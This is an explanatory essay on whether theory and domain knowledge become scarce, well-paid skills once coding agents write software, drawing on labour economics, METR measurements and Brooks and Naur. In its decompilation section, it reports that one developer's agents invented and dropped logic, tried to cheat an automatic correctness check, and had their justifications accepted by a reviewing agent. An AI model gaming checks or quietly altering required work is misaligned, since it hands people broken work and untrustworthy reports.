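# Whether theory and domain knowledge become the scarce human skills as AI takes over implementation

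## The argument and its premises

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps from a person's instructions. Earlier AI tools mostly suggested the next few lines to a programmer. By late 2026, agents write a large part of the world's new software, and engineers, economists and teachers have changed their advice about what to study. They commonly recommend leaving the coding to machines and learning both the theory behind software, such as algorithms and mathematics, and the field the software serves, such as payroll law or structural engineering. They expect these skills to become scarce and therefore well paid.

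In *Domain Expertise Has Always Been the Real Moat* (May 2026), the software developer Aaron Brethorst argues that the hard part of building software was always understanding the domain, not writing the code. Before building a payroll system, a programmer had to learn how garnishments (court-ordered deductions from wages) work, which deductions come off before tax, and what happens when the pay rate changes partway through a pay period. The code only recorded that understanding. With an AI agent, a person can now get the program without acquiring the understanding, so projects are limited by whether anybody can tell that the output is right.

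Brethorst imagines a logistics dispatcher with no software training and a strong engineer who is new to medical billing. The dispatcher can see at once that no driver could legally work a shift that an agent has scheduled. The engineer may accept a billing rule that runs cleanly and passes the engineer's own tests but is wrong in a way that costs money. Before agents, the engineer had better prospects, because an engineer could slowly learn the dispatcher's field, while the dispatcher was never going to spend years learning to build reliable software. Agents let the dispatcher produce code, but nothing comparable gives the engineer ten years of dispatching experience. Brethorst puts the highest value on people who have both skills, since they can check that the code is sound and that its answers are correct. He advises experienced engineers to pick a real field and learn it the way they once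 learned a programming language.

Michael Lokshin, a lead economist at the World Bank, came to a similar view from development policy. In *It was never the keyboard*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Lokshin (2026) disagrees with the many policy reports that treat weak digital skills as the main thing that will keep poorer countries from benefiting from AI. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, carefully phrased requests got noticeably better answers. Newer models infer what people mean and ask when they are unsure, so training in how to talk to them loses its value within months. Knowing what to ask keeps its value. A newcomer to astropaleontology asks whether there are dinosaurs on Jupiter, learns that there are not, and doesn't know what to ask next, while a planetary scientist asks how well the Webb telescope can detect methane on distant planets, and each answer leads to another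 question.

Lokshin addresses the objection that less skilled workers gained most from AI in studies of customer service, professional writing and consulting. He replies that those studies measure who benefits today, and that AI will probably take over the structured tasks they cover completely. For tasks that require judgement, he cites a trial among Kenyan entrepreneurs in which stronger business owners gained from an AI adviser and weaker ones lost.

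Brethorst is mostly worried about checking the answer and Lokshin about asking the question, and both recommend knowledge of a field. Neither argues for learning algorithms or mathematics. The closest either comes is Brethorst's remark that the ideal person also knows the code is sound. The popular advice to learn theory and domain knowledge therefore needs separate support for theory, but people often give it without distinguishing the two.

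### The terms, applied to a payroll program

Suppose a firm wants a program that pays its staff every two weeks.

Implementation is turning a settled design into working code. For example, once somebody has decided that a payroll program should read hours from a timesheet, apply a rate, subtract deductions and send a file to the bank, implementation is getting a computer to do that.

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the field the software serves. For example, if an employee works 40 hours a week and their pay rises from $20 to $22 an hour after the first week, gross pay for the fortnight should be 40 × 20 + 40 × 22 = $1,680. A program that applies whatever rate is in force on payday gives 80 × 22 = $1,760, overpaying by $80 with no sign of trouble. If the employee also puts $100 into a pension before tax, and we assume a flat tax of 20 percent for simplicity, tax on the remaining $1,580 is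 $316 and take-home pay is $1,264. A program that calculates tax before deducting the pension contribution takes $336 in tax and leaves the employee $1,244. A programmer could write either version, but would need to know the payroll rules to tell which is correct.

Theory is general technical knowledge taught in courses, such as algorithms, mathematics and formal logic. Suppose the employer has 200,000 staff and the program must catch anyone who appears on the payroll twice. Comparing every record with every other takes about 20 billion comparisons. Sorting the records first, so that duplicates end up next to each other, takes roughly 3.5 million, plus one pass down the list. That fact has nothing to do with wages and would be equally useful to someone cleaning up a library catalogue.

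Knowledge can be codified or tacit. Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can write down and teach, so a model can learn it from text. Tax tables and the sorting trick are examples. Tacit knowledge is know-how gained through practice that its holder cannot fully put into words. Brethorst's example is a person who has reconciled a thousand payrolls. Such a person might glance at a total and sense that it is wrong before working out why. Theory is nearly all codified because it is what courses teach. Domain knowledge comes in both forms, and the mix varies considerably by field.

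Judgement is deciding what is worth doing, which option to take and whether a result is good enough. A firm uses it to decide whether to build a payroll program or buy one. If a test on Thursday finds a fault that would underpay three people, the firm also has to decide whether to run Friday's payroll anyway and correct those three by hand, or delay everybody's wages. Knowing the law and how long the repair will take helps with that decision, but somebody still has to weigh these considerations against each other.

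### Scarcity and the six premises

Economists call a skill scarce when its price is high because employers want more of it than people are willing or able to offer at a lower price. To find scarcity, they look at the return to a skill, which is the extra pay that goes with having more of it. Important or difficult skills aren't necessarily scarce. A payroll clerk has to be able to read, but reading earns no premium in a country where almost every adult can do it. Adding long columns of figures in one's head quickly and accurately is as hard as it was a century ago, but employers stopped paying for it once machines could do it.

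This matters for the advice because its supporters mostly offer evidence that domain knowledge or theory is important, or that it takes a long time to learn. They need further premises to conclude that it will command a high price. The full argument has six premises.

1. Machines do implementation cheaply. An agent can turn the settled design of the payroll program into working code for far less than a programmer's wages.
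2. Someone must still say what to build and check the result. The rule for a raise in the middle of a pay period has to come from somewhere, and somebody has to notice if the program applies a different one.
3. Saying and checking need theory and domain knowledge. A person who knows neither payroll law nor anything about algorithms cannot state the rule exactly, and cannot tell $1,680 from $1,760 as the right answer.
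4. People supply this knowledge better, or more cheaply, than models do. Otherwise the firm would ask a model for the payroll rules as well as for the code.
5. Demand for people with this knowledge grows as software gets cheaper. Firms that could never afford a payroll program of their own now commission one, and each program needs someone to specify and check it.
6. Few people can acquire the knowledge quickly. If a short course were enough, newcomers would flood in and bring the price back down.

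The conclusion is that the price of theory and domain knowledge rises, and that students should therefore learn them.

Each premise rules out a different way for the price to stay low. Premise 4 excludes the case where a firm badly needs payroll knowledge but can get it from a model for pennies. Premise 6 excludes the case where the firm needs human experts but can choose from thousands of newly trained ones. Premise 5 is the least intuitive of the six, because cheaper code could just as well mean that a firm builds the same programs with fewer people of every kind. In the hopeful case, expertise is what economists call a complement to AI, an input that becomes more valuable as AI gets cheaper. The opposite is a substitute.

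Brethorst and Lokshin rely most on premises 3 and 4. Lokshin calls domain expertise "the input that AI cannot supply". Both also rely on premise 6. Lokshin writes that domain knowledge builds up over years of practice, and Brethorst describes engineers learning a field by shadowing experts and making mistakes in live systems. Neither says much about premise 5, but without growing demand a firm might need only a handful of such experts, and high wages for a few people are a poor reason for a whole cohort of students to change course.

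The argument can also hold for theory and fail for domain knowledge, or the reverse. Models learn from text, including algorithms textbooks, so premise 4 makes a different claim about theory than about the habits of an experienced payroll clerk. Premise 6 also differs, because universities already teach algorithms to large classes, while nobody teaches the experience gained from a thousand reconciliations that way.

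The last step of the argument, from a rising price to advice for students, requires the premises to hold while those students are working. Someone who starts a degree in 2027 will sell the skill from about 2031, possibly for forty years. Brethorst is writing for experienced engineers choosing a specialism for the next few years, who need the premises to hold only for that long.

### How much implementation machines already do

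The usual measure for premise 1 comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model by its time horizon. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update with more long tasks, put Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025, at one hour and Claude Opus 4.5, from the end of that year, at a little over five, with an uncertainty range from under three hours to about twelve. The latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. According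 to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the report shows recent models finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, with that length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate of the doubling time was seven months.

Faisal notes that METR estimated, rather than measured, most of the human times for the new tasks. These horizons apply to tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR also tried models on work that calls for judgement. Its staff found that none of the AI evaluations the models designed were useful, although the newest models did better than those of a year before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ordinary work inside a company is also harder for models than a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026)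 used internal data from OpenAI and Google and arrived at horizons of minutes at an 80 percent success rate, a stricter bar than METR's 50 percent.

The share of code that developers hand over to AI varies, and at AI companies it can be all of it. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months by January 2026, according to Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026). At Google, AI writes 75 percent of new code, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and engineers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Across the profession the figure is lower. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), a survey of over 15,000 professional developers between May and July, gives averages of about 47 percent for code that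 agents write entirely, 38 percent for code that people write with some AI help, and 27 percent for code that people write alone. The averages add up to more than 100 because respondents chose ranges. One developer in five wrote nothing without AI. Only about 22 percent left more than four fifths of their code to agents, and senior developers did so more often than juniors.

The number is lower again for public code repositories. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted the marks that agents left on pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of the 1,990 most recent pull requests it sampled in late November, 17.8 percent carried one. In October the share across 32 programming languages was 30.1 percent. Both figures are minimums, because many agents leave no mark and much of their work is submitted under the developer's own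 name.

None of these percentages measures how much of a developer's job AI has taken over. JetBrains deliberately called its groups of respondents "coders" because its survey covered how people produce code, not the rest of software development.

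## When cheaper implementation raises the value of other skills

An agent that writes code takes over part of a developer's job, and how pay for the rest changes depends on which part it takes. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) presents a theory of this effect and tests it on almost forty years of American pay and employment data. The paper begins with two office jobs that computers transformed at about the same time.

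### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

In 1980, accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock, updated the records and worked out prices. Much of the work in both jobs followed fixed rules that programmers could turn into software. The amount of work a computer could do would have suggested that the two jobs would fare alike.

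| | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose 39 percent, while about a third of their jobs disappeared. Software took over their filing and arithmetic and left them the discrepancies, which take training to resolve. Inventory clerks' pay fell 13 percent after inflation, while their number nearly tripled. Scanners and inventory systems took over tracking and pricing, which had been the hard part of their job, and left them the counting, stocking and weighing.

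Autor and Thompson explain the difference with two assumptions. The first is that tasks are bundled, so a worker must be able to do every task in the job that machines have not taken over, because handing some of them to someone else takes time and explanation. Professionals file their own travel receipts, for example, because only the traveler knows what each expense was for. The second is that someone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one, but not necessarily the harder ones. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the job.

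If machines take an occupation's easy tasks, the people who can do the hard one spend more of their day on it, produce more and earn more. Their numbers shrink relative to the jobs that newcomers are entering. If machines take the hardest task, anyone can do the remaining work, so newcomers arrive and pay drops to the level of other jobs that need no training. In the model, an occupation's pay therefore rises while automation works through its easier tasks, then falls in a single step when automation reaches the last hard one. Several years of rising pay for software architects would be consistent with either a safe profession or one about to lose its hardest task.

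To test this on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson scored how expert each task is from the vocabulary used to describe it. Specialists develop their own words for things they discuss often, so a rare word that appears mainly in one field suggests expertise. "Elasticity" is such a word because it nearly always comes from economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it could come from a novel, a legal brief or a medical text. Autor and Thompson scored the words in the US government's task descriptions for 1977 and 2018, then matched tasks worded differently in the two lists by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. For file clerks, the 2018 list no longer included operating a keypunch but added entering data into a computer system.

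Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher paid roughly 16 percent more in 1980 and 31 percent more in 2018. After controlling for education, the premiums were about 14 and 17 percent. When an occupation's score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, its pay typically grew about 1.8 percent more than it otherwise would have, and its employment about 5 percent less. Separately, a 10 percent increase in the number of tasks in an occupation went with about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more employment. Coding agents change how hard the remaining tasks in software jobs are and also reduce the number of tasks.

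The evidence is better for pay than for employment. Computers mostly took over routine tasks, so to get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's score would have changed if it had lost every routine task it had in 1977. The calculation predicted changes in pay well. It predicted changes in employment only after they dropped four occupations where the number of jobs had collapsed, among them telephone operators and textile machine operators. Automation and foreign competition seem to have left very little for people to do in those four. Autor and Thompson assume that some tasks always stay with people, so their theory doesn't cover a profession that machines take over almost entirely.

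Average pay can also rise because lower-paid people leave, and Autor and Thompson could not say with confidence how much of the effect came from that. Their score relies on rare words, so it misses hard work that people describe in plain ones. Managers' tasks score low because they are described in phrases like "prepare plans" and "improve efficiency", and among managers the higher-scoring occupations if anything paid less. The method picks up theory and domain knowledge, which have specialised vocabularies, much better than it picks up judgement.

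### Whether coding was the expert part of software work

In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay for a Stanford collection, Autor and Thompson argue that whether AI makes a developer's other skills more valuable depends on the developer. Boilerplate code, looking up syntax and routine debugging were the easy part of a senior engineer's job. Without them, the engineer spends more time on architecture and difficult problems, and pay should rise. For a junior developer, writing working code was the part of the job that took the most expertise. They expect entry-level pay to fall, though employment may grow as people who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills enter the field. Overall, Crane and Soto (2026) found in *AI and Coder Employment* that US coder employment has kept growing since ChatGPT appeared, but much more slowly.

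Brethorst's logistics dispatcher is the sort of newcomer that Autor and Thompson have in mind. Agents help the dispatcher by lowering a barrier, but they lower it for every other dispatcher too, so the dispatcher's gain is weak evidence that dispatching knowledge is becoming scarce. In Autor and Thompson's model, when a job loses its hardest task, people who enter it earn more than they did before, people already in it earn less, and the job ends up paying what other easily entered jobs pay.

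The ladder also fits software badly. Autor and Thompson put all expertise on one scale to keep the mathematics manageable, so of any two workers, one can do everything the other can. But a strong engineer who is new to medical billing and a billing clerk who can't program can each do things the other can't. Once agents write the code, the hardest remaining task depends on the product. In a payroll program it is probably applying the law on garnishments and mid-period raises. In a database engine it is probably working out the algorithms and showing that two people writing to the same record at once cannot corrupt it. On this reasoning, domain knowledge earns the premium in payroll and theory in databases, as long as agents can't also do those tasks.

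### Spotting the next improvement

Autor and Thompson sort tasks by how hard they are. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, separate the skill of carrying out an idea from the skill of having it. (The title comes from Steve Jobs, who described computers as bicycles for the mind.)

In their model a worker improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round the worker spots something to improve with probability γ (gamma), which they call opportunity judgement. If nothing comes to mind, the process ends. If something does, the worker puts in effort e, and implementation skill s determines how far that effort goes. The result is worth v(se) and the effort costs c(e), so each improvement brings a net benefit of

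M = v(se) − c(e),

where the worker picks the level of effort that makes M largest. With probability γ the worker gets M and then faces the same situation again, so the value V of the whole process satisfies V = γ(M + V). Rearranging gives

V = γM / (1 − γ).

Suppose an improvement is worth 2 and takes effort that costs 1, so M = 1. A worker with γ = 0.5 makes one improvement on average before running out of ideas, so V = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. A worker with γ = 0.8 makes four on average, so V = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If a tool makes implementation effortless for both, M rises to 2 and their totals become 2 and 8. The gap between them widens from 3 to 6, although the worker with better judgment still gets four times as much.

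Better tools, by contrast, make implementation skill matter less. For their results on inequality, Agrawal and colleagues use a formula in which a tool of quality θ (theta) adds θ/s to the value of each improvement, so a worker with half the skill gets twice the help. Suppose two workers have the same γ, but one has s = 1 and the other s = 0.5, and a successful improvement is worth 2. Without a tool, M is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. A modest tool, with θ = 0.2, raises these to 1.2 and 0.9. At θ = 1 both workers get 2 without any effort, so implementation skill no longer matters and only a difference in γ would separate them.

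The model reconciles two sets of findings that seem to conflict. Studies of call centers and coding assistants found that weaker workers gained most from AI, whereas computers widened pay gaps over several decades. In the model, if people differ more in implementation skill than in judgement, a tool first narrows the gaps between them, then widens them as it improves. Lokshin dismisses the same workplace studies because they measure who benefits today, and the model shows how that pattern could later reverse.

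There is little direct evidence on judgement, and Agrawal and colleagues found little research that measures the different skills separately. The closest evidence they cite is an experiment by Roldán-Monés at a university debating competition, where an AI tool made weaker debaters clearer and made stronger ones more credible and better at refuting their opponents. They also cite work by Teodoridis on the Kinect, a Microsoft games accessory that gave researchers ready-made machine vision. Specialists in machine vision published less afterwards, while generalists who could see uses for it gained more. The specialists were the ones who knew the technical theory, so this case is some evidence against the advice to learn it.

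The widening gap between 2 and 8 also depends on the tool not changing γ. If the tool doubles M and also raises everyone's γ to 0.8, both workers get 8 and the gap disappears. This is plausible because a novice can easily raise γ by asking a coding agent what is missing from a payroll program. An agent trained on the standard rules will probably mention garnishments. Agrawal and colleagues write that generative AI "provides aspects of both types of judgment".

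They are nevertheless optimistic about people, because they assume that a fully automated system works with judgement fixed in advance. Suppose such a system detects 95 percent of the openings that a person with γ = 0.8 would notice, so its own γ is 0.76. It makes about 3.2 improvements on average where the person makes 4, because a single missed opening ends the process. To match the person, each of its improvements would have to be worth about a quarter more. They conclude that better tools can make full automation less attractive, since the tools make a person's flexible judgement worth more. That follows only if automated judgement doesn't improve along with the tools, which is hard to believe when coding agents already plan, test and correct their own work over many steps.

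Their other kind of judgement is payoff judgement, α (alpha), which is knowing what to do with a result. Given a diagnosis, a physician can identify a treatment with probability α. An AI that diagnoses more accurately is worth far more to a physician who can treat the conditions it detects than to one who can't, so in this case α and the tool are complements. In software, an example of α is being able to tell whether a finished payroll run does the job.

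Better tools don't always raise the value of payoff judgement, the ability to make use of a correct feature, because people put in less effort when a tool helps them. Suppose a correct feature is worth 10. Without an agent, a careful developer gets it right 90 percent of the time, and we subtract 4 for effort. With an agent, the developer does much less, so we subtract only 0.5, and the feature is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who can always make use of a correct feature (α = 1) goes from 9 − 4 = 5 to 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, a gain of 2.5. Someone who can do so half the time (α = 0.5), and puts in the same effort, goes from 4.5 − 4 = 0.5 to 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, a gain of 3. The tool is therefore worth more to the person with worse judgement. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in general, payoff judgement makes a tool more valuable only if people succeed more often with the tool than without it,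 after adjusting their effort.

Theory and domain knowledge can each contribute to both kinds of judgement. Someone who knows algorithms can see that a slow payroll run needs a sort, and someone who knows payroll can see that the run mishandles a raise. The model describes who gains if these abilities stay with people, but it gives no reason to prefer one course of study over another.

### How much more software people would buy

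Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's output is elastic, meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises the quantity sold by more than 1 percent. They acknowledge another explanation for their example of accounting clerks, which is that firms needed fewer clerks because they had all the accounting they wanted. The fifth premise of the popular argument, that demand for knowledgeable people grows as software gets cheaper, also depends on how much more software people buy when its price falls.

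Suppose every project takes 80 hours of coding and 20 hours of specifying and checking, and every hour costs the same. If agents make the coding free, a project costs a fifth of what it did, and the number of projects multiplies by 5^e, where e is the price elasticity of demand.

| Elasticity e | Projects (before: 1) | Hours of specifying and checking (before: 20) | Total human hours (before: 100) |
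|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 224 | 224 |

At an elasticity of e = 0.5, specifying and checking grow 2.2 times, while total human work on software falls to about 45 percent of its previous level. It would therefore be accurate to tell students both that specification is a growing field and that software needs less human work overall. Demand for specifying rises at any elasticity above zero, but total hours return to their previous level only when e reaches 1.

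Agents may also take over some of the 20 hours. If 10 remain, a project costs a tenth of its original price, and at e = 0.5 people work about 32 hours across all projects instead of 45. The total falls below the original 20 hours once each project needs fewer than 4 hours of human work.

The fixed proportions are a simplification, but a reasonable one. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted successive AI tools. With all the tools together, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved batches of code changes) but only 30 percent more releases of finished software. From this gap, the paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. Zero would mean fixed proportions, and 1 would mean that a firm could replace human effort with AI output fairly easily. The estimate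 is closer to zero largely because people still have to review and ship the work.

For software, e is much less certain. Bessen (2026) argues in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* that demand for software has been elastic for decades. Output per US developer grew 3.9 percent a year from 2003 to 2022 and 6 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, but total software output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent, so employers needed more developers. The number of developers reached 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT was released.

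However, output can grow faster than productivity for reasons other than price. Smartphones, cloud computing and richer customers would all have raised demand for software even if it had never become cheaper, so we can't determine e from Bessen's figures. Bessen also considers productivity gains of around 50 percent, and a fivefold fall in cost would take buyers much further along the demand curve. The report draws a comparison with textiles, where cheaper cloth increased mill employment for over a century, until people had plenty of clothes and lower prices no longer brought in many more sales.

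There are some early hints that people may not use more software just because more is produced. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, markedly so in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find them. The data also leave out software that firms build for their own use, which would usually include payroll programs. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) recommends measuring continued use and maintenance as well as counting new projects. That seems right for measuring demand for skills too, since nobody needs to keep the rules up to date in a program that people abandon after a week. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes whether cheaper production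 will expand demand more than proportionally as an open empirical question.

### Who else can specify

Spending more hours on specifying doesn't automatically mean better pay for it. Autor (2026) asks in his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics* whether it is correct to equate bottlenecks with rising scarcity. Autor and Thompson (2026) compare two jobs that both keep traffic from colliding in their slides *Expertise* (distinct from the paper on clerks with the same title). Median earnings are $36,370 for crossing guards and $137,380 for air traffic controllers, and only the controller's job is hard to fill from the general population.

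The table of elasticities holds the hourly price constant, which requires enough people to do the extra specifying. The obvious candidates are the coders whose hours the agents have replaced. At e = 0.5, the agents free 80 hours of coding per original project, while the extra specifying takes only 25. If about 31 percent of the freed hours move to specifying, supply meets demand and the price of specifying stays the same.

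The hourly rate for specifying depends heavily on the share of displaced coding hours that move into it. If no coder can make the switch, there are still only 20 hours of specifying available, enough for one project. Customers bid against each other until a project costs what it did at the start, and the specifiers collect the whole sum, which is five times their old hourly rate. If a tenth of the displaced hours move across, the rate is about 2.6 times the old one. If half of them do, it falls to a little over half of the old one, and specifiers are worse off than before the agents arrived, even though together they do three times as much work. But at e = 1.5, the extra specifying work is more than double the displaced hours, so the rate rises even if every coder retrains.

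In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson write that when new expertise becomes valuable, it usually benefits different workers from those whose expertise has just lost its value, and displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. Moving from coding to specification is a much smaller change, however, at least when the coder needs to learn theory. Many coders have already taken an algorithms course, and the rest can take one now. Displaced coders are therefore serious competition for a student who plans to make a living from theory alone.

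They are weaker competition for someone with ten years in payroll, who competes mainly with other people who know payroll. Of the 1.11 million accounting clerks in 2018, a good many could tell an agent what a payslip should look like, and a firm need only pay enough to draw one of them away from their current work. Domain knowledge should therefore gain the most value in fields that have few practitioners, or whose practitioners already earn so much that hiring one to specify software is expensive.

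## Whether implementation can be separated from understanding

The calculations in the last section counted coding and specifying as separate blocks of hours, as if a firm could hand the coding to an agent and keep the rest. The advice to leave coding to machines depends on the same assumption. Two papers from the mid-1980s, which programmers still argue about, give different reasons to doubt that the work can be divided this way.

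### Essence and accident

In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties come from the data, the rules and the ways they interact, which stay the same in any programming language. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as an awkward language or a long wait for a shared machine. In a payroll program, working out the order of the deductions is an essential difficulty, and getting the punctuation of a loop right is an accidental one. Brooks wrote that "the hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it," and he thought that earlier inventions had already removed most of the accidental difficulties.

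Theory and domain knowledge each help with difficulties that Brooks considered essential to software. Large programs are complex because they contain more different parts, and the interactions between parts multiply faster than the parts do. Theory offers methods for keeping track of these interactions. Programs also have to conform to rules that many institutions made at different times for their own reasons, and Brooks called much of this complexity arbitrary. No algorithm explains why a law caps garnishments at a particular level, so somebody has to know or find out.

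If accidental work takes a share a of all effort and a tool removes it completely, the whole job goes 1/(1 − a) times as fast. Removing half the effort doubles productivity. A tenfold gain needs a = 0.9, but Brooks doubted that the share was that high. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, AI tools raised commits 2.8-fold but releases only 1.3-fold. If commits stand for coding and releases for the whole job, coding used to take roughly 36 percent of the work (0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77, and 1/0.77 ≈ 1.3). Eliminating coding effort would then speed up the whole job by a little over half. Commits are a crude measure, and firms may still be learning to ship faster, but the result fits Brooks's view that writing code was the smaller part of the work.

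However, this limit applies only to tools that do none of the essential part, and agents do some of it. An agent asked for a payroll program will also choose how to store pay rates and propose an order for the deductions. Faster coding helps with specifying too. Brooks thought clients could not say exactly what they wanted until they had tried some versions, so he recommended quick prototypes and programs that grow piece by piece. A payroll manager can now try several versions in an afternoon. The gain may therefore be larger than the formula allows. But if people find out what they want by trying versions, specifying and coding alternate throughout, and nobody can finish specifying before handing over the coding.

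### Naur's compiler

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' grasp of how the program deals with the world, and that code and documents are secondary. He doubted that this grasp could exist outside programmers' heads. Following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, he called it a theory, but this section calls it "understanding" to avoid confusion with theory in the sense of algorithms and mathematics.

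Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design and the first group's personal advice. In several major cases they proposed patches for things the compiler's structure could already handle, even though the documents discussed the features they needed at length. The first group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's advice. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

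The same thing could happen to a payroll program. Suppose it stores each fortnight as blocks of hours, each with its own pay rate, so that it can handle a raise after the first week. The firm then introduces a night-shift premium. Someone who understands the program sees that night hours can be stored as blocks with a higher rate, while someone who doesn't may add the premium after pension and tax have been calculated, so that neither is deducted from it.

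Naur concluded that a program dies when its team disbands, even if firms go on running it, and that reviving it from documents alone is "strictly impossible". He thought new programmers had to learn by working beside the old ones, much as people learn a musical instrument. If that wasn't possible, he preferred that a new team throw the code away and start again.

Naur's reason was that changing a program well means seeing how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and nobody can reduce that kind of resemblance to rules, just as nobody can write down criteria for recognising a face or a tune. Computers now recognise faces and tunes although nobody has written down the criteria, so the lack of rules no longer shows that only people can have the understanding. The compiler case is harder to dismiss, because capable, motivated readers had full documents and still missed what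 mattered.

### Games, where the original is the answer key

Hobbyists who rebuild old video games face a more extreme version of Naur's problem, since they usually start with neither documents nor source code. They want source code to modify a game, move it to a new machine or find out how it works. In matching decompilation, they write new source code until it compiles to the same machine code as the original, byte for byte.

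TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes AI's recent success at decompilation to a clear pass-or-fail test, which lets an agent keep trying for hours without a person grading its work. Better tools and volunteer effort also helped. Agents finished many of the games in the news after people had spent five or six years rebuilding them.

The limits of coding agents in decompilation shifted quickly. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, a 2025 post, the hobbyist Chris Lewis wrote that relying on an agent alone wouldn't get anyone far. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, published in February, Lewis (2026) reported stalling at around 75 percent of the racing game Snowboard Kids 2, "perhaps for good". By August, in *Decompiling a Nintendo 64 Game in 84 Days*, Lewis (2026) reported finishing the original Snowboard Kids in 84 days, compared with 596 for the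 sequel. Lewis had nearly two years of practice by then, and experts stepped in on about 4.8 percent of the matching commits. In October, decomp.dev, a site that hosted tools for decompilation projects and tracked their progress, announced that it was closing. Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that, according to the site's administrator, a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, and AI had broken the community side of the work.

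The programmer Maurice Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, tried the same kind of project, but for the first month his agents had no definition of correctness to work against. Three agents rebuilt a 2009 shooter and a fourth reviewed their code. After four weeks they had covered about 80 percent of the game, which launched, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but wrong, because the agents had invented some logic, dropped other logic they deemed unnecessary, and replaced simple memory reads with far slower lookups. Heumann blames the missing definition. He also wanted the code modernised and portable, so a difference from the original didn't automatically count as a mistake, and the reviewer accepted any justification the other agents gave in their comments.

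Heumann then postponed modernising and added an automatic check that compared each function with the original. The agents at first tried to cheat the check, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, but the rebuilt game now has 99 percent of the original's functions, and 83 percent match byte for byte.

Even a perfect match leaves out part of what Naur meant by understanding. One function in Snowboard Kids 2 passes a number along but replaces anything below 4 with 4. Lewis's C version does exactly that, but it contains no explanation of why the minimum is 4. Someone designing new levels might need to know the reason, though a player who wants the same game on a new computer doesn't.

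People separated implementation from understanding long before AI. In 1982 Compaq cloned the built-in software of IBM's personal computer by having one team write a specification and another build from it. Willison (2026) reports in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* that agents can do a version of this in hours, while teams once needed weeks or months. The two are harder to separate in business systems, because users may not want an exact copy. *From Black Box to Blueprint* describes rebuilding part of an old system without its source code. The team took its reconstructed specification to users and administrators to confirm what the system was meant to do.

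### An ordinary codebase

Most programmers at companies have no original to compare their work against, because their job is to make the software do something new. In *You have to beat the models at something*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argues that because code now costs about a hundred dollars a month, an engineer has to offer something that a model in the same position wouldn't.

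Goedecke doubts that moving into harder engineering will help for long. At the start of 2026, he listed making working changes to large codebases among the things models couldn't do, but by August he had removed it. He expects that if models can find new results about the Riemann hypothesis, they will soon write solid kernel drivers (the low-level code that connects an operating system to hardware). A speciality can still be useful in the meantime. In November, Goedecke wrote that models were terrible at designing software that uses AI models.

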